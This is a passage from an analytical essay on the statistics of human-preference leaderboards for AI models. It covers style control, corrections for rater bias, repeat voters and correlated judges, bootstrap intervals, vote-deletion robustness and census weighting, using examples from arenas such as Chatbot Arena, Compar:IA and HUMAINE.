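Supporters of style control can point to experiments in which raters overlooked errors in longer or more confident answers. Opponents can answer that headings help readers find information and that a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between models' raw scores and their use of formatting. This correlation could arise if formatting won votes that the models didn't deserve, or if better models organized their answers better.

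If strong models write longer answers, giving every model its own score should in principle separate the effect of length from differences in strength. On Compar:IA, including these scores lowered the estimated increase in odds for bold text from 29.1% to 11.0%, and for vocabulary variety from 32.3% to 16.8%.

A model's score captures only what is constant across its answers, and its longer answers may also be better. Suppose models A and B are compared on 1,000 questions. On half of them their answers are equally long, and on the other half B's are twice as long as A's.

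| | Equally long answers | B's answer twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 275 | 200 |
| Votes for B | 225 | 300 |
| Lead on the score scale | A by 0.20 | B by 0.41 |

B wins 525 votes to 475, so the raw ranking puts B ahead by 0.10, or 17 Elo points. Style control treats the result for equally long answers as the difference between the models and attributes the rest to length. It puts A ahead by 0.20, or 35 Elo points, and estimates a separate bonus of 0.61 for the longer answer.

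Readers may simply like long answers, in which case A is better on both halves. Or B may write more when a question needs a fuller explanation, and its longer answers may really be better. The next table shows A's and B's true positions for different mixtures of these two effects.

| Part of the 0.61 that is bias | Equally long answers | B's answer twice as long | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
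| None | A better by 0.20 | B better by 0.41 | B better by 0.10 |
| One third | A better by 0.20 | B better by 0.20 | Equal |
| All | A better by 0.20 | A better by 0.20 | A better by 0.20 |

Every row uses the same votes. The raw ranking is right if none of the bonus is bias, and the style-controlled ranking is right if all of it is. Between these extremes, A is the better model overall if bias accounts for more than about a third of the bonus. The bias can also fall outside this range. If B's extra text is padding that makes the answers worse, the bias is larger than 0.61 and A leads by more than 0.20.

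Another problem is that style control applies the same coefficient to every model. One model may write long answers only to difficult questions, while another pads every answer. If their answers are equally long on average, style control lowers both scores by about the same amount.

People may want different things from an answer, whereas the argument so far has treated quality as the same for everyone. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an early draft of an economic study of LMArena votes, found that users' tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, length, tone and formatting, while a model's perceived quality was strongly associated with its benchmark results. If so, style control removes the average user's taste in style. A reader who dislikes long answers might find the adjusted ranking more useful than the raw one, but a ranking that counted length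 against a model would serve them better.

### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on the measured features, without implying that either rank is the true one. They also want arenas to specify the adjusted rankings in advance. This seems important because Claude 3 Opus could be 8th or 14th on Arena depending on the features, so someone who chose them after seeing the results could favor a particular model.

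How arenas describe the adjustment also matters. Scale AI presents its controls as a way to measure "core model capabilities", and Compar:IA tells visitors that style control removes the influence of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues would prefer arenas to say that the adjustment may also remove part of what makes an answer complete. They call the adjustment a defensible choice, but not a way to recover the one correct ranking.

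They recommend randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical answers to see how the votes change, the same remedy LMSYS had hoped for in 2024. An arena could do this easily for bold text and headers, because software can strip them without changing the words. Length would be harder to vary, since someone has to decide what to cut.

The adjusted ranking may also be the better default for a practical reason, even if it removes some deserved credit. Developers can add bold text or extra paragraphs far more easily than they can make a model more accurate, and a raw ranking rewards them for doing so. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this concern but could not measure how much developers respond to the incentive. Style control weakens the incentive only for the features it adjusts for, so a developer could still gain votes with a warmer tone on a leaderboard that adjusts only for length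 and formatting.

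## How noise, repeat voters and shared tastes limit correction

Style control estimates one coefficient for length from tens of thousands of votes, so chance has little effect on it. Correcting for each rater separately relies on far less data, because most people vote only a few times.

### A bias estimated from 20 votes

When two items are about equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2/√n after n votes. If one item is clearly better, the standard error is larger. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, uses this formula to calculate how many votes a leaderboard needs. The formula also gives the standard error of a rater's estimated bias toward one kind of item, if the analyst already knows the items' scores.

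With 20 votes the standard error is 0.45, so a 95% interval extends about 0.88, or 152 Elo points, in each direction. An unbiased rater who judges 20 evenly matched pairs has a 26% chance of picking the same kind of item at least 13 times. The estimated bias would then be 0.62 or more, which is larger than the preference for length that reversed the ranking in the first example.

Correcting for such an estimate can increase the error. Suppose raters' true biases scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the analyst estimates each rater's bias from 20 votes and subtracts that estimate from the rater's later votes. Those later votes are typically off by 0.3 before the correction and by 0.45 after it, because the error of the estimate replaces the bias. The correction helps on average only if it uses at least 45 votes per rater.

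These errors mostly cancel out in a large crowd. With 500 raters, the average error would be about 0.02 with the correction and 0.01 without it. With ten raters, it would be 0.14 (25 Elo points) with the correction and 0.09 (16 Elo points) without it.

### Shrinking the estimates toward zero

A better correction takes account of how noisy each estimate is. If τ is the standard deviation of the true biases and e is the standard error of the estimate, then

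corrected estimate = raw estimate × τ² / (τ² + e²)

For 20 votes, the multiplier is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or 0.31, so the analyst would shrink a raw bias estimate of 0.62 to 0.19. The multiplier approaches 1 as a rater casts more votes. The next table shows the typical error that remains in a rater's later votes when τ is 0.3.

| Votes used for the estimate | No correction | Full correction | Shrunken correction |
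|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The shrunken correction is never worse on average than the other two, but with 20 votes it removes only a sixth of the error. The analyst also has to estimate τ from how much more the raw estimates vary than noise alone would explain.

The LASSO that Xu, Xiong and colleagues used for position bias also pulls estimates toward zero, but it sets most of them to exactly zero. It therefore suits a crowd in which only a few raters are biased, whereas proportional shrinkage suits one in which every rater is slightly biased.

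Neither method helps with a bias that the whole crowd shares. In BARP, the votes do not determine the raters' average bias. If the analyst shrinks only the raters' terms, the fitted terms will therefore average exactly zero, and any shared bias will end up in the items' scores.

### What repeat votes are worth

Votes by the same person are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by one person, which is 0 if the first vote says nothing about the second and 1 if the person always votes the same way. If N votes come from people who cast m votes each, then

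effective number of votes = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to comparisons of AI models. The design effect comes from the variance of an average, where each vote adds its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 other votes by the same person.

If 500 people cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Their 10,000 votes are worth about 3,450 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as a calculation with 10,000 would suggest. The same total is worth very different amounts depending on how many people it comes from:

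| People | Votes per person | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 3,450 |
| 100 | 100 | 920 |
| 50 | 200 | 480 |

At this correlation one person's votes are never worth more than ten independent votes (1/ρ), however many that person casts.

A correlation of 0.1 is fairly high. It would arise if every vote compared the same two evenly matched models and people's leans toward one of them had a standard deviation of about 0.7. With the standard deviation of 0.3 used above, ρ would be about 0.02 and the 10,000 votes would be worth about 7,100 independent votes.

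A few heavy voters can reduce the information in a set of votes by more than the average number of votes per person suggests. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Liu and colleagues used, 33,000 conversations came from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 each. Using that average for m, the formula at ρ = 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 28,600 independent votes. But 42 raters cast at least 4,321 of the votes. When people vote unequally, m should be an average that weights each person by the number of votes they cast, which is at least 15 here. The set is then equivalent to at most about 13,500 independent votes.

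Using one ρ for all votes is a simplification, since a person's lean affects some pairs and not others. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that add a random amount to each item's score for each person, so that two votes by one person are correlated if they share an item. In its main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities where they might spend a semester, with the option of expressing no preference. A good knowledge of Italian raised the chance of choosing Milan over an otherwise equally attractive university from about 44% to 80%. An Italian speaker would probably favor Milan in most of its five comparisons, so those five votes are weaker evidence about Milan than votes from five different students.

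These models are more realistic but hard to fit. The likelihood contains an integral with almost as many dimensions as there are items, which is manageable for six universities but requires approximations for a leaderboard of 100 AI models.

Ferrara found that, with the total number of votes fixed, BARP did slightly better with fewer raters who each voted more. This seems to conflict with the formula, but BARP removes each rater's estimated lean and the correlation it causes. An analyst who doesn't model raters individually should prefer many people with few votes each.

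### Errors that everyone makes together

Recruiting more people reduces the effect of correlation among one person's votes, but not the effect of correlation between people. If k people judge the same question and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are no more reliable than about ten independent ones.

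*Odds Law* also proves that as the number of voters grows without limit, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If one question in five misleads most people, the majority of a very large crowd will get that fifth of the questions wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations for nine AI judges from seven families of models. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right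 more than 99.9% of the time.

Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a related method that estimates each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. The formula also applies to people, but the size of the correlation may differ. Each "correct" answer was the majority choice of 100 people, so a mistake most of them made would have counted as correct.

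In these examples, several judges answer the same question, but visitors to an arena mostly bring their own. A mistake caused by one question will therefore average out over thousands of others, while a shared preference for long answers will not. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated gap between two evenly matched models if all raters lean toward one of them by 0.1, or 17 Elo points.

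| Independent votes on the pair | Error from noise (Elo points) | Error from noise and shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 17 |

The two sources of error are equally large at about 400 votes. Beyond that, more votes of the same kind help little.

### Resampling votes or people

Leaderboards often calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the old data. To bootstrap by vote, a program draws 10,000 votes at random from a set of 10,000, returning each one before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits the ranking to this new set, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's scores.

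Bootstrapping by vote treats every vote as independent. To bootstrap by person, the program draws people and includes all the votes of each person it draws. All 20 votes from someone who strongly favors one model then enter or leave the data together, so the results vary more. In the example with 500 people, if a model won 45% of the votes, the interval would be about 44% to 46% when bootstrapping by vote and about 43.3% to 46.7% when bootstrapping by person.

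*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) shows the difference on real data, though its groups are comparisons that share a context, not votes by one person. It ranks four AI models by their research ideas, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 within a group. The gaps between the models were large enough that the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

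*CoArena* adjusts for repeat voters with a formula instead of the bootstrap, and publishes intervals only when there are more voters than scores to estimate. If three people had cast all 211 votes in its five-agent example, it would publish the scores without intervals. This seems right, because three people are too few to show how much voters differ.

Only the first kind of bootstrap is possible with votes from the French arena Compar:IA, because the public dataset has no user identifiers. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore could not test whether votes by the same person are correlated. As a partial check, they resampled whole calendar weeks. In their formatting model, bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, and resampling by week widened the interval from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. In the full model, the interval for bold text hardly changed.

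Resampling by week keeps together the votes of a school class that uses the site for one afternoon. It separates the votes of someone who returns every week, so the intervals may still be too narrow. An arena could fix this without revealing who its users are by replacing each account or browser with a random code. (People who clear their cookies would still count as several voters.)

Even a bootstrap by person cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, because every resampled crowd has the same bias.

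### Two votes out of 57,477

A different check looks for the few votes that most affect a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked how many votes an analyst would have to delete to change the leader. They used an approximation from robust statistics because trying every set of votes would take far too long.

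They fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, then calculate how much the gap between the top two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. The change is largest for surprising results, such as a leading model's loss to a very weak one. They then delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, refit the model to the rest, and check whether the order has changed. Because of this refit, every change they report is real. The approximation can miss sets of votes whose removal would also have changed the order, so some rankings may be more fragile than the method suggests.

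| Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena votes date from when two versions of GPT-4 led the rankings. In both decisive votes, one of those versions lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Study* that people may cast such votes because they click the wrong button or aren't paying attention, though nobody can know what a particular user was thinking.

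The result mainly shows how narrow the lead was. If a model has 4,000 votes, deleting one surprising loss raises its score by about 0.2 Elo points, so two deletions could reverse a lead of about half a point at most. The margin of error with 4,000 votes is at least 11 points, so it was already reasonable to treat the two models as tied. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 runs on Chatbot Arena and in every run on the other arenas.

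Arena's published ranks allow for uncertainty by placing one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Even under that rule, deleting 29 votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.05% of the total, was enough to change which models were in first place. Confidence intervals therefore don't fully protect a ranking from a few unusual votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but they also find that rankings are more robust when scores are further apart. MT-bench compares only six models, so its scores may be further apart.

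The method selects votes by their effect on the ranking, which does not measure bias, because a vote can have a large effect without being wrong. Routinely deleting such votes would be a mistake, since an analyst could use the same method to put a preferred model first.

A biased ranking can also pass the test easily. In the earlier example, a shared preference for length gave the worse model 55% of the votes. With 10,000 votes, restoring the right order would mean deleting more than 1,000 of them, or 10%. By this measure, the wrong ranking would be more than three times as robust as MT-bench's.

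### HUMAINE and the census

Visitors to an arena are self-selected, so they may differ from the people whose preferences a ranking is meant to describe. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to fix this with HUMAINE, a project that paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 AI models. Each person chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and then picked an overall winner and a winner on each of four narrower criteria, with ties allowed.

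All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants like these, so the company gains if its customers conclude that open arenas have the wrong voters. The concern about arenas is still reasonable, and Prolific has published the votes so that others can check the analysis.

Petrova and colleagues used stratified sampling, setting recruitment targets for 22 groups instead of taking whoever came. The groups were defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, and each supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The ranking model gives every AI model a general score plus an adjustment for each group. If a young Hispanic Democrat compares two AI models, the predicted gap is the difference between the models' general scores plus the differences between their adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and party. The ranking model shrinks all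 adjustments toward zero, and it shrinks those for a dimension such as ethnicity more strongly if the groups on that dimension show little sign of differing.

The last step is to weight the adjustments by the census:

population score = general score + sum of (group's share of the population × group's adjustment)

The actual formula also multiplies the sum by a constant, because it covers three dimensions. Weighting raters to match the population can change which model leads. Suppose younger people put model A 0.3 ahead of B, older people put B 0.3 ahead of A, and 80% of the raters are young. The unweighted average puts A ahead by 0.18. If only 40% of the population is young, the weighted average puts B ahead by 0.06.

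Weighting reduces precision. In this example, each older rater counts six times as much as each younger one, so 1,000 raters give only as much precision as 500 with equal weights. Stratified sampling avoids most of this loss by recruiting the right mix of people.

In HUMAINE, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because each group has only a fraction of the votes. But the study divided people at least as finely by ethnicity and politics as by age, so chance probably does not explain why the shifts were about twice as large for age.

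The winner did not depend much on the weighting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project, says the group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

### How age can matter when demographics explain 1%

Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, seems to contradict the finding on age. By then the project had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but the only 1% figure it backs with a measurement is for how much raters write in their comments. Prolific also found almost no relation between demographic groups and styles of judging, such as preferring one model on every criterion or trading one criterion against another.

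Prolific resolves the contradiction by distinguishing individuals from groups, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose model A wins 55% of votes against model B among younger people and 45% among older people, and both groups are equally large. Knowing a voter's age allows a correct prediction of their vote only 55% of the time, and age explains 1% of the variation in votes. Yet A is 35 Elo points ahead of B in one group and 35 behind in the other. Where models in the middle of a table are only a few points apart, that 70-point difference is enough to move a model many places.

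The update also reports that no method Prolific tried could predict more than about 66% of individual choices. Prolific based its predictions on each answer's length, structure, caution and flattery, along with quality scores from an AI model. Adding an AI judge that was given both conversations raised accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the judge was also given the rater's earlier reasoning.

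This ceiling leaves open whether the remaining 34% is noise. To find out, Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice. If they often changed their minds, much of the 34% would be noise. If they rarely did, people would be responding consistently to something nobody has measured, which a correction such as style control could not remove.

The choice of pairs may also explain part of the ceiling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.66 gives the stronger model a 66% chance of winning, so even someone who knew all the true scores could not, on average, predict more than 66% of votes on such pairs. Petrova and colleagues matched models whose contests were hard to predict, because those votes improve the ranking fastest. If the newer votes came from the same procedure, the ceiling should be low.

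### Flattery

Prolific had an AI model score how flattering each answer was. An answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. When the analysis included a separate score for every model, the figure fell to 12% (95% interval 10% to 15%), which would turn an even contest into 53 against 47. Achieving the user's goal mattered more, at 28%, and longer answers did slightly worse.

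The drop from 33% to 12% after adding the models' scores suggests that models that flatter more also tend to win more, for whatever reason. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to flatter, but in that case adding the scores should have raised the estimate. The remaining 12% is not experimental evidence either, though it did not change when Prolific also controlled for how well the answer achieved the user's goal.

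Removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence hardly changed the ranking. The adjusted and ordinary rankings had a correlation of 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth place to tenth. Raters' preference for flattery may matter more in training, where a reward model would learn to reward flattery in every answer.

### Why reweighting leaves a shared bias in place

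Census weights change how much each group counts, but not how the people in it judge. If every group adds the same amount c to a model's score for flattery, the population score contains

sum of (group's share × c) = c

because the shares add up to 1. In the example with younger and older raters, suppose both groups also gave A an undeserved 0.2. The weighted average would then put A ahead by 0.14 instead of B by 0.06, and no other set of weights would remove the 0.2. If one group had a stronger taste for flattery than the other, weighting would change the size of the bias, but only to the population's average.

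Weighting also corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. A 60-year-old who takes paid surveys online may be more at ease with computers than most people of that age, and giving this person more weight does not correct for that difference. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out gender, education and income.

It may also be unfair for people who vote more often to have more influence. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, so that everyone has the same total influence before any demographic weighting. They trained AI models on the choices of a panel of 145 people, drawn by lottery to match the American population, and tested the models against principles written by a representative panel of Americans. These models did better than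 those trained on everyone's unweighted choices. Weighting all the raters by their chance of selection helped less, which is surprising because that method is equivalent to averaging over all possible panels. The main experiments used only one panel, so it may have been a lucky draw.

Giving each person equal influence on a leaderboard would prevent a few enthusiasts from deciding close contests. It would not correct for a preference that the enthusiasts share with everyone else. If that preference were for flattery, and developers responded by making all their models more flattering at the same rate, the gaps between the scores would stay the same and the leaderboard would not show the change.
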